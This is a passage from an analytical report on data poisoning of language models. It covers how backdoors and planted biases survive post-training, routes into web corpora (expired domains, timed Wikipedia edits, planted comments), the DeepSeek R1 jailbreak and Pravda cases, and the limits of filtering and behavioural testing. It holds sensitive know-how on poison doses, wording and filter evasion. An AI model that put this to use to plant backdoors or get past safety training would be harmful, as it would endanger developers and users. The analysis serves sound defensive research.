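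A test of A's model before post-training would also have understated the danger. Straight after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload at least once on 30.2% of everyday-trigger prompts (from 1.3% to 85.0%, depending on the run) and on 0.4% of rare-trigger prompts. Supervised fine-tuning raised these figures to 92.0% and 13.1%. DPO hardly changed them, and reinforcement learning only lowered the rare-trigger figure slightly. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format, which allowed it to act on what it had learned from the poisoned documents.

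### How small a dose survived

C would need half a million documents to poison 0.1% of the corpus, and that many would be hard to plant covertly. The team therefore repeated the experiment at lower rates, using the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare trigger. They could afford only one training run at each rate. With 0.01% of the tokens poisoned (50,000 documents), the finished agent produced the payload at least once on 0.8% of the prompts. With 0.0005% poisoned (2,500 documents), it did so on 1.4%. The researchers attribute the higher figure at the lower poisoning rate to chance.

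The 1.4% figure represents about 14 of 1,000 prompts, and about 22 payloads in 32,000 tries. The same model produced none on the same tasks without the trigger, so the poison probably had an effect, though a very faint one. Some heavily poisoned models produced the payload on as many as 1.0% of prompts that contained no trigger. A single run cannot show that 2,500 documents would reliably leave a usable backdoor in an agent.

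The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 longer documents of the gibberish experiment. Almost the same quantity of poison dependably produced gibberish but had a barely detectable effect when the payload was running an attacker's command. The two results do not contradict each other, because the command payload was harder and was measured after post-training. However, the fixed count for a simple behaviour cannot be applied to a deployed agent. If such a count exists for running an attacker's command, it is above 250 documents, and perhaps far above 2,500.

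Another pair of runs shows how uncertain the numbers are. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens produced the payload on 20.8% of prompts, against 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Dilution by the extra clean text may explain some of this gap. Luck may explain the rest, because the smaller model also produced the payload more often than models of its size had on average with 500,000 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens. One run per setting is not enough to separate the two.

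### Backdoors that later training switched off

Clean training has removed backdoors in other experiments, including the kind that worries B most. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 were refusals of harmful requests. Altering 90 of the refusals (2%) made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Further preference training on clean data, using either DPO or PPO (a reinforcement-learning method in which a second model scores the answers), reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero at every model size.

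Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without erasing it. They base this on runs in which they poisoned both the fine-tuning data and the preference data. In their 1.7-billion-parameter model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs brought the success rate to 100%, while putting the whole 1.5% into the preference data gave 92.8%. With PPO, poisoning the preference data alone had almost no effect, but poisoning the fine-tuning data as well largely succeeded in the bigger models, so the earlier poison evidently contributed something.

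Those runs do not quite show that a backdoor can return after clean training has switched it off. Their preference data were already poisoned, so the second stage may have failed to remove a backdoor that was still active. A run with clean DPO between the two poisoned stages is a better test, and in that run the backdoor did not return. It is therefore possible, but not yet shown, that clean training leaves a backdoor dormant. This would matter to B, which might fine-tune the certified model for its own purposes and could reactivate a dormant backdoor if its new data contained the same trigger.

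More pretraining on clean text can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models, whose backdoor made them switch from English to German, for at least 1,700 more steps on clean data alone. The backdoor's success rate slowly fell from almost 100%. How fast it fell depended on how the poison had been spread over the earlier batches, but not in any simple way. In one set-up it fell sooner than in another but was higher after about 3,000 steps. Because they compared only three set-ups, the researchers did not draw a general rule.

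Even 3,000 steps are only about 2% of Pythia's full pretraining run, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the backdoor would remain after a long stretch of clean text. C's documents would also be scattered through the corpus, so each new one would refresh the backdoor. Slow decay protects A mainly against poison that happens to appear early in training.

### Planted dispositions without a trigger

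A disposition that appears in every conversation is more likely than a backdoor to be changed by post-training, because ordinary training examples can affect it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested this by taking models with a planted preference for one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, and fine-tuning them with supervised learning on clean conversations and safety examples. The table shows how much more often these models preferred the favoured company than clean models of the same size did, with poison making up 0.1% of the tokens.

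| Model size (parameters) | Shift after pretraining (percentage points) | Shift after clean fine-tuning (percentage points) | Share of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The largest model was trained on about 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest, because the corpus grew with the model, yet it kept a smaller share of the bias. A higher poisoning rate also made little difference after fine-tuning. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising the rate a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%, increased the shift after pretraining from 11.2 to 19.0 points, but the shift after fine-tuning only from 2.3 to 2.6 points.

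This fits with Zhang's finding that planted beliefs persist, since a shift of two points is still measurable, but so small a shift is less useful to a propagandist. A state that flooded the web with praise for its position in a border dispute might leave a trace in A's model that only a careful statistical test could detect. If the trend continued, a leading model would keep even less, but Graf and colleagues tested models only up to 1.3 billion parameters and no later training beyond supervised fine-tuning.

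Other dispositions have proved more durable. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether text about AI in the training data affects how a model behaves when told that it is an AI assistant. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, adding about 1% synthetic documents such as news articles, stories and textbook chapters. One model's documents depicted AI systems that deceived people or sought power, while another's depicted AI systems that faced the same temptations and behaved well. They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios that required a choice between a good and a bad action.

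Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the bad action in 45% of the scenarios for which the team had written documents. The model trained on stories of bad AI did so in 51%, and the one trained on stories of good AI in 9%. The good stories also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% in scenarios with no matching documents, but the effect of the bad stories did not carry over to those scenarios.

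All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good stories chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model, so the planted disposition had survived. But the model trained on the bad stories also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice's team suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. C could therefore plant a disposition that A's later training reverses.

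Timing also mattered. When the researchers added stories of good AI only in the last 1% of base training, the finished model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time without the standing instruction. Spreading the stories through all of training gave 13.2% but took ten times as much synthetic text. They also found that, on a different schedule, bad stories could cause a lasting increase in bad choices. But an outsider does not decide when a document appears in training, and only the developer or an insider could insert text late at that density (half of the final billion tokens).

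Even the slower method needed more than five billion tokens of synthetic text, or about seven million documents, which is far more than anyone could slip into a corpus unnoticed. Ordinary web text may be a larger influence. When Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from the corpus, the rate of bad choices before post-training fell from 45% to 31%, although nobody had planted that discussion to change a model. So A may find a troubling disposition in its model that came from the web and survived post-training, with no involvement from C. But the scenarios were simple two-way choices and the researchers trained each model only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

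### What seems to decide survival

Whether a planted behaviour survives appears to depend most on whether the later training addresses that kind of behaviour. The agent's command backdoor and the refusal backdoor from Sanderson's team were both subjected to DPO on pairs drawn from the same public collection of safety data. The command backdoor stayed at about 91%, while the refusal backdoor fell to nearly zero. The pairs taught models how to respond to harmful requests, which is the behaviour the refusal backdoor altered, and had nothing to do with file paths or commands. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the stage at which the backdoor was planted, so this comparison is only suggestive. The same explanation would also account for why gibberish survived in Zhang's models while harmful compliance did not.

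If so, A is best protected against the behaviours it already trains against. A developer cannot write corrective examples for a payload it has not thought of, and a hostile state would presumably choose such a payload.

The wording of the poisoned documents affected how well the behaviour survived. Most earlier poisoned documents imitated chat transcripts in which the user gave the trigger and the assistant responded with the payload. Hu's team compared such transcripts with documents that stated in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the payload. After post-training, the rates in the 4-billion-parameter model were 3.2% for the everyday trigger and 0.0% for the rare one with transcripts, compared with 92.7% and 10.5% with prose. The team suggest that a transcript teaches a pattern of response, which clean conversations then overwrite, while a statement teaches something like a fact,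 which the model can still apply after learning a new format. They did not test this explanation directly.

Plain prose is not always better than text with question-and-answer labels. In the experiment on rival companies, unlabelled text left no effect in the 1.3-billion model after fine-tuning (−0.3 points), while labelled text left an effect of between 2 and 3 points. These differences are small, but they suggest that the best wording depends on what the attacker wants to plant. Prose is a problem for A because it has no tell-tale format for a filter to catch.

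The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu's larger agents were more vulnerable than smaller ones trained on the same corpus with the same poison, while Graf's larger models kept less of the planted preference. Both results could hold if larger models are better at learning in general. They would learn a rare trigger more firmly in pretraining, and post-training examples almost never contradict a response to a trigger that they don't include. Those examples do contradict a general preference, so larger models would lose more of it. Hu's team expect the danger to be at least as great in leading models, which are hundreds of times larger than theirs, but they present this as an extrapolation.

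Finally, survival depends on the stage at which the poison enters and how much training follows. When Sanderson's team ran DPO and then PPO, a backdoor planted at the DPO stage survived better than one planted in fine-tuning, which had one more stage to get through. Results are mixed for agents with backdoors planted during fine-tuning. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports outcomes from complete erasure to full persistence after further fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that backdoors survived better if they were initially strong and if clean training happened to push the parameters in a compatible direction. An attacker who hands over a finished model can arrange both conditions, but C, who only publishes text, cannot arrange either with much confidence.

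C's documents enter at the earliest stage, so their effects must survive the most training. None of these experiments used nearly as much post-training as a leading model receives. Hu's agents had reinforcement learning on 200 tasks, and the models of Zhang's and Tice's teams had none. Heavier post-training might remove a backdoor, or it might leave it intact because the trigger never appears during that training. Many developers also end pretraining with a phase of higher-quality text, and nobody has tested how this affects poison from the earlier web data.

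This evidence gives B, which has found a trigger that makes A's model drop its refusals, some reason to look first at A's own post-training. Experimenters have planted that behaviour by altering a few dozen fine-tuning examples, though an insider would probably also have to tamper with the preference data, or with whatever stage came last. No published experiment has planted it through pretraining and seen it work after safety training. But the one team that tried used chat transcripts, and nobody appears to have repeated the attempt with plain prose, which raised the agent's success rate from 3% to 93% in a different experiment. A could reasonably reply that C may have been the first to try planting the behaviour that way.

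## How outside text gets into a training corpus, and the cases reported so far

In the experiments described so far, researchers put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves. C can only publish text. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, then has to find the text, and the text has to get through the software A uses to clean its corpus. All 250 documents in the gibberish experiment reached the model, so C would have to publish more than 250. How many more depends on how many the crawler misses and the cleaning software removes.

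### Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether an outsider could alter a widely used training dataset. Poisoning researchers had long assumed that an attacker could do this, and had studied only the effects.

The researchers began with image datasets. Many of these contain only captions and web addresses, because storing billions of pictures is expensive and raises privacy and copyright problems, so anyone who trains on one must download the pictures themselves. When a listed website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures from the same addresses. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the pictures in either of two datasets with several hundred million entries each. They bought a few domains from each of ten datasets, served only error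 messages, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. On a private copy of one dataset, altering 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total) was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases.

Poisoning Wikipedia required a different method, because volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train on periodic snapshots. The snapshot software copied articles in a fixed order on a public schedule, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An edit made just before that moment enters the snapshot and stays there even after volunteers remove it from the live page. The team estimated from 18 months of editing history that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison, and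 the most exposed had a rate of 25.3%. The team changed no articles, and they expected editing limits and address blocking to keep a real attacker well below these rates.

Six of the datasets now include a digital fingerprint of each picture, so that a downloader can reject any file that has changed. This makes the dataset smaller. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. The same check cannot work for the web as a whole, because pages change all the time and there are no trusted originals to compare them with.

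The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains in this way, by searching for websites that had changed both owner and pictures. They found one in the older collection, which belonged to a speculator showing advertisements, and none in the larger dataset they checked.

### Comments on other people's websites

Both methods work only on sources that the attacker can identify in advance, and these make up a small part of a modern corpus. Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open corpus used to train the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that adds roughly two billion pages a month, supplies 97%. An outsider who owns no popular websites can still get text into that archive by posting on other people's sites. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf's team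 estimated how often a comment under an ordinary web page would end up in a finished corpus.

They split the journey into three steps and multiplied the probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

For the first step, they scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release of late 2025 and detected comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they took saved copies of pages with comments, replaced the real comments with their own, and ran the program that developers use to turn web pages into plain text. This program throws away menus and other clutter, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived it. They then applied the filters used to build Dolma 3, which 5.5% of the remaining pages passed. The result is

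0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13% (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%). To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, an attacker who picked pages at random would therefore need 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 attempts. The table follows those attempts through each stage, with the filters listed separately.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left from 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
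| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,640 |
| Page passes simple rules (length, repetition, blocked sites) | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| Software classifies the page as English | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% | 250 |

Most of these attempts take almost no effort, since an automated program can skip pages that have no comments. C would need to post about 6,500 comments, which spammers do routinely and a state could do too.

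The job seems harder than that, judging by some of the team's own figures. The 3.4% includes pages where comments are visible but a stranger can't add one. In a separate tally of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23%) let people post without an account. If C used only those, it would have to look at more than 800,000 random pages to find enough, though it would post the same number of comments. But an attacker need not choose pages at random, and could avoid much of the loss in the table by skipping pages in other languages.

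It is even less certain that 250 comments would be enough. The planted comments were questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 12,500 tokens of poison, 3% of what Souly's team used. Nobody has tested whether so little text, spread over 250 pages about other things, would plant a backdoor. C could write longer comments, but these might pass the filters at a different rate.

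The content of the comments had little effect on whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. When the researchers had a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds, using the filters' decisions as feedback, the comments did not pass significantly more often. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The filters grade a page as a whole, so a false or malicious comment is more likely to pass if it appears under a decent article.

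Graf and colleagues simulated all of this, posting comments only on copies of website software running on their own machines, because live tests could have harmed real sites. Spam protection that doesn't show up in a saved page would lower the success rate. The sampled pages were already in the archive, so the calculation also assumes that a crawler returns after the comment appears. The filters came from a single open corpus. Leading companies run their own crawlers and keep their filters secret, so the true rate for a model like A's could be several times higher or lower.

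The team found that advertisements fail as a route into the corpus, though they had looked equally promising because advertisers pay to put their own text on thousands of websites. A crawler like Common Crawl's saves the page as the server sends it and does not run the scripts that fetch the advertisement. Of more than a million advertising slots in the archive, 93% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared, but inside sealed frames whose text does not become part of the page. None of the readable text came from an advertiser.

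### Text written by another party's model

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which removes some kinds of poison more often than others. Graf's team tested this with a commercial model that rewrote each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Random gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents. In documents meant to switch off refusals, the harmful answers survived 70% of the time, but the trigger, a rare string, survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore removes most backdoors with a strange-looking trigger but leaves most propaganda in place. An everyday trigger, such as the file paths in the agent experiment, might survive as often as propaganda does, but nobody has tested this.

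Rewriting also means that A trains on text from a model A may not have built. If C's company made that model, or someone has compromised it, the rewritten text could contain something that was not in the original pages. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on threats to American AI systems, that compromised models could pass hidden loyalties to their successors in this way.

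The text need not look suspicious. In 2025 researchers described an effect called subliminal learning. They had a model with a particular trait, such as a fondness for owls, write unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on that text picked up the trait. (The experiment with German and the user called Michael relied on a similar transfer.) According to Banerjee and Aarne, this works only if both models derive from the same base model. That would confine the danger mostly to developers who build on C's openly published model, or who train a new model on text from a related one.

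That restriction may not hold for every version of the attack. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a variant that uses ordinary instructions and answers, instead of numbers, to make a model favour a subject such as Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The experimenters removed every example that mentioned the subject and fine-tuned models on the rest. They report that the preference still appeared in four models from three families, made by OpenAI, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Banerjee and Aarne add that a language model used as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even when given a full description of the attack.

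A dataset can also be poisoned through its explanations even when its answers are correct. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) considers an attacker who uploads worked solutions to a public repository, where other developers download them to improve their models' reasoning. The questions, logic and final answers are sound, but the attacker inserts the unwanted behaviour into the reasoning text. Training on the data improves a model's scores on standard tests, which gives developers a reason to use it.

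In these fine-tuning experiments, the poisoned text makes up much or all of the data, so they do not show that AI-written pages scattered across the web could pass a trait to a model in pretraining. The experiments also make it harder to tell outsiders from insiders. Under the rule set out earlier, someone who posts a dataset for anyone to download is an outsider. A foreign company that A pays to generate or rewrite training text is an insider because A gave it access, and A could have chosen another supplier.

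### DeepSeek R1 and the text in public code repositories

The case most often cited as a real poisoning of a commercial model concerns R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) is the first-hand account. Marco Figueroa worked on a programme that pays people for finding security flaws in AI models. Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of someone who publishes jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safety training. By early 2025 Pliny had a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub with jailbreaks for more than 25 models. A short request that referred to this work by name made R1 drop its refusals. Figueroa and Pliny say the request worked without a live internet connection, and conclude that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the repository.

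If they are right, the case matters a great deal for A and B, because public text would have planted in a commercial model a way of switching off refusals that survives post-training. Zhang's team failed to do this in the laboratory. The timing also fits. In July 2024, Dominick Romano, who hosted online discussions on AI, suggested that text planted then would show up in models about six months later, and R1 came out in January 2025.

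The account does not prove that the repository was the cause, because Figueroa and Pliny show none of DeepSeek's training data and report no controlled comparison. DeepSeek published R1's parameters, so anyone could have run the model offline and tried the same request with an invented name in place of Pliny's. If the invented name had worked equally well, the repository would not have been the cause.

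An alternative explanation is that R1 searched the web while it answered, as many chatbots do, which would make this prompt injection and not poisoning. At about the same time, Pliny announced a similar success with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. The Stack reported him saying that this trick "leverages their search tool to prompt inject the model" with text he had put online months before. Vitaly Simonovich, a security researcher at Cato Networks, told The Stack that the Qwen case was indirect prompt injection, but that it could become data poisoning if a model learned from the same repositories. Figueroa and Pliny say that R1 did not use search, but they give no evidence.

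R1 may also have been easy to jailbreak. Pliny's repository held jailbreaks for more than 25 models, which shows that people often get past refusals without poisoning anything. And R1 could have learned who Pliny is from ordinary coverage of his work. If so, asking it to behave like one of his freed models was asking for an imitation, and training data would explain part of the result just as it explains a model's knowledge of any public figure, without anyone having planted a trigger.

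Training on the repository is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation. Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless later stated as fact that Pliny "successfully backdoored" R1, and used the case as their example of attacks that are already taking place.

### The Pravda network

The best-documented attempt by a state's supporters to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that about 40 are in Russian and use domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine. Hardly anyone reads the network's sites, and The Decoder cited an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, concluded in February 2025 that the real audience was probably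 AI models, and called the practice "LLM grooming". Its researchers inferred this aim from the network's behaviour, and described it as a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard, as quoted by Meduza (2025), said the network infiltrates the "retrieved data" of chatbots, which points to live search. Many reports nevertheless treated the results as evidence of poisoned training data.

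A later study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (October 2025), found a much smaller effect. It put 13 questions based on Kremlin claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each chatbot every question four times from a city in Britain and four times from one in Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the link to back up the falsehood. The paper criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for choosing obscure ones that could slip past safety filters, and for counting answers that had flagged a story as disinformation.

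They argue that the citations came from "data voids", subjects that few reliable sources have covered. Nearly all the Pravda links appeared in answers to very specific questions, for example about alleged biological laboratories in Armenia, that matched Pravda stories and little else. They reason that if grooming had worked, the links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

The two explanations are less opposed than this suggests. A propagandist who publishes thousands of stories that nobody else covers will be cited on those subjects, and the researchers note that someone may create a void on purpose. Their sample was also small, with 13 questions asked on a single day in April 2025. Their results do undermine the impression that chatbots commonly repeat this material to ordinary users. But Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews in July 2026 that Gemini and other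 chatbots were citing an outlet under EU sanctions, including for a claim that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products.

All these tests used chatbots connected to search, so they cannot show whether any of the propaganda entered a model through training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, addressed that question. It found that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a complete list of its pages for crawlers, which makes it easy to copy.

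DFRLab tested whether a model had absorbed such text by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article and letting it continue. Meta had not put this model through post-training, so its continuations are closer to the raw training data than a chatbot's answers. The model produced a nearly word-for-word copy of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. But the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda material existed, so the test could not show whether any model had learned from Pravda.

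Results for other operations were mixed. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, but the model reproduced none of the text that DFRLab tried. DFRLab takes this as a sign that archived pages do not always enter the training data. That is true, but a model can also learn from a page without memorising it, so the result does not prove that Meta's filters had removed the site. The crawler missed the articles on Glassbridge, a network of pro-Chinese websites, because the pages load them by script, as advertisements do. Press releases on the same sites were not loaded by script, and the model reproduced one, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, almost exactly.

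RT and CGTN publish openly for human readers, and a model that has memorised their articles has learned what was on the web. This is data poisoning only if someone published the text in order to change a model, and nobody has proved that intent, even for Pravda. A model that has memorised an RT story also won't necessarily present it as true, and may call it false when a user asks.

DFRLab goes further than its evidence when it says that so much propaganda will "almost certainly skew" future models and that only a complete retraining could repair one. Forty thousand pages are at most 0.002% of one monthly release of Common Crawl, before any filtering. In the experiment on rival companies, poisoning 0.001% of tokens affected the largest model, but ordinary fine-tuning undid most of the effect without retraining from scratch. Those tokens all concerned a single comparison, while Pravda's pages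 cover thousands of subjects. A lasting effect is most likely on a narrow topic about which little else exists, or in a language with little text online. A small state that trains models mainly in its own language is therefore more exposed than the United States or China.

### Which states would have motive and means

Banerjee and Aarne judge that states are the most likely attackers. Governments increasingly use AI in intelligence analysis, software development and weapons, so a hidden behaviour in a rival's model could be very useful to them. States have also sabotaged sensitive technology before, as when the Stuxnet malware damaged Iran's nuclear programme. In their analysis, the risk of getting caught deters states, because exposure could damage diplomatic relations and provoke retaliation.

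The two researchers think insiders and terrorist groups are moderately likely to try, but that terrorists are less likely to succeed. They also list AI systems that develop goals of their own, but think current models lack the ability. They leave out criminals because they think ransomware and theft pay better. Hu's command-line agent makes that less convincing, since a backdoor that runs an attacker's program on many users' computers would be useful for both ransomware and theft. They also leave out lone enthusiasts such as Pliny, the subject of their one real example.

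Poisoning a corpus costs little. Carlini's team needed $60, and a few thousand comments cost little more. A state's advantages are that it can wait years for the next generation of models and repeat the attempt at every training run. Banerjee and Aarne describe poisoning from outside as "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot know which documents will get through or what the model will learn from them. In their fictional example, set in 2028, Chinese operatives reduce this uncertainty by stealing the passwords of engineers at an American AI company, studying its data filters, and then flooding public code repositories with text that passes them.

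Knowing the filters might matter more in that case than it did for Graf's comments, because someone who controls an entire repository can shape everything the filters grade. But the break-in exposes C to discovery in a way that anonymous publishing does not. It changes A's position too, because A could have protected its engineers' accounts.

C must also be able to use what it plants. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that intelligence services could have people they already have inside companies and government agencies slip a rare trigger into files that the model reads. An everyday trigger needs no insider, but A's own tests are more likely to set it off. Propaganda needs no trigger, but the two researchers consider it the least worrying form of subversion because it is fairly easy to detect.

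None of these cases is a confirmed backdoor planted by one state in another state's model. Pravda comes closest to a state campaign, but its material has no trigger, and nobody has shown that it changed a model through training. In the R1 case a private individual was responsible, and live search or an ordinary jailbreak could explain the result. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none exists. Carlini's team could search for bought-up domains because a sale leaves a public record, but a comment from a throwaway account looks like millions of others. The victim of a working backdoor also has no reason to look for one. Still, if A blames C for the trigger that B has found, A cannot cite any of these cases as a precedent.

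## Whether the developer or an inspector could find it

If A certified a model without knowing that it contained C's backdoor, A may simply not have found it, perhaps because A hardly looked. Or perhaps no search that others could fairly expect of a developer at the time was likely to reveal it. A could truthfully deny knowledge in either case, but B has more reason to blame A if A skipped an easy test than if A ran every known test.

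What counts as reasonable effort changes over time, since a method published in 2026 could not have helped A in 2025. Hindsight also makes the poisoning look easier to find than it was. Once B hands over a trigger that consists of a rare string, A can search its stored corpus for that string and may soon find the poisoned documents, but before B's discovery A did not know what to search for. In fairness, A should be judged by what it could have found in the corpus, the model's behaviour or its parameters without knowing the trigger.

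### Filtering the corpus

A does not have to catch every poisoned document. In the gibberish experiment, 100 documents failed to plant the backdoor at any model size and 250 succeeded, so a filter that let through 100 or fewer would have been good enough. If N poisoned documents reach the filter and K of them would do no harm, the filter must remove a share of at least

1 − K/N

The table works this out for K = 100 and, for comparison, for a lower and a higher value.

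| Poisoned documents that would do no harm (K) | 250 reach the filter | 2,500 reach the filter | 25,000 reach the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 60% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 60% | 96% |

Only the figure of 100 is based on an experiment, which tested one simple backdoor. K could be lower for better-written poison and higher for a harder payload. For the command-line agent, it may be in the thousands.

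C can easily respond to a better filter by publishing more documents. These documents will probably resemble one another, so a filter that misses one is likely to miss most of them. A filter that catches 96% of the poison in a laboratory's test set could therefore catch all of C's documents, or none.

False alarms are the other difficulty. A corpus of 260 billion tokens holds about 155 million documents of 1,680 tokens each, so a filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would flag about 1.5 million of them. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned documents, only about one flagged document in 6,200 would be poisoned. A could discard everything the filter flags, because developers already discard far more than 1% of the text they crawl. But reading it all would be impractical, since at five minutes per document it would take one person about 65 working years. A might therefore remove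 the poison without learning of the attack.

Discarding text does more harm when the false alarms are concentrated in one type of document. A filter strict enough to stop poisoned documents about command-line work would also remove genuine manuals, which an agent needs to learn that work. Reading a random sample of the corpus can't replace filtering, because inspectors would have to read about 1.9 million of 155 million documents to have a 95% chance of coming across even one of 250 poisoned ones.

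### Poison that looks like ordinary text, and poison without the payload

The prose documents in the agent experiment had no chat labels for a filter to match, and those with the everyday trigger had no strange string either. Hu and colleagues spread the documents over about 10,000 technical topics and 50 styles, so software that removes near-identical pages would probably have caught few of them. The team conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all such documents, with few clues to identify them.

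However, every document contained the same download address. A could look for obscure addresses that recur across thousands of unrelated pages, although installation commands for popular software also appear all over the web. Poisoning that trains a model to stop refusing requests would not leave this clue, because its payload is not a fixed string.

An attacker may be able to poison a model without putting the payload in the corpus. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made models learn to answer a secret prompt of random tokens with a secret response, although neither sequence appeared in the training data. They wanted to give dataset owners a way to check whether someone had trained a model on their data.

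Their method uses the fact that every text a model trains on pushes its parameters in some direction. Starting with a clean model, they calculated the push that the secret prompt and response would give. They then searched for other text that gives nearly the same push, by making the following quantity as large as possible:

cos( ∇ log p(secret response | secret prompt), ∇ log p(poison text) )

Here ∇ is the gradient, the list of small parameter changes that would raise the probability fastest. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction.

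In one experiment, researchers added poisoned text to the training data of new models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The text was designed to teach the models a secret response to a secret prompt, and it made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. Given the prompt, the largest model ranked the secret response so high among its likely continuations that the probability of this happening by chance was below 1 in 10⁵⁵. Ordinary benchmark scores did not change significantly. Neither the prompt nor the response appears in such a corpus, so an inspector who had been given both would still find nothing by searching the text for them.

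A would probably have stopped this poison, because it was close to gibberish. Bouaziz and colleagues ran a standard quality classifier over it, which rated every piece as low quality. An attacker must also know the developer's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the general design of the model, and must train a similar model first. The experiments did not include post-training. A developer that let in such a backdoor because it had no quality filter could hardly claim reasonable effort. The developer's claim would be much stronger if someone learned to write such poison as readable prose.

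### What testing the model's behaviour can establish

A can also test the finished model with many prompts and count the failures. Suppose the model fails on a share p of some kind of request. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if A draws 10,000 requests at random and sees no failure, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on requests of that kind is below about 3 in 10,000. With a million requests, the bound is about 3 in a million.

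The bound applies only to the kind of input A tested. The poisoned command-line agents passed all 300 ordinary requests, which puts their failure rate on such requests below about 1%. But the everyday trigger set off the largest agent in about half of all tries, and that agent's ability scores were unchanged, so they didn't reveal the poisoning either.

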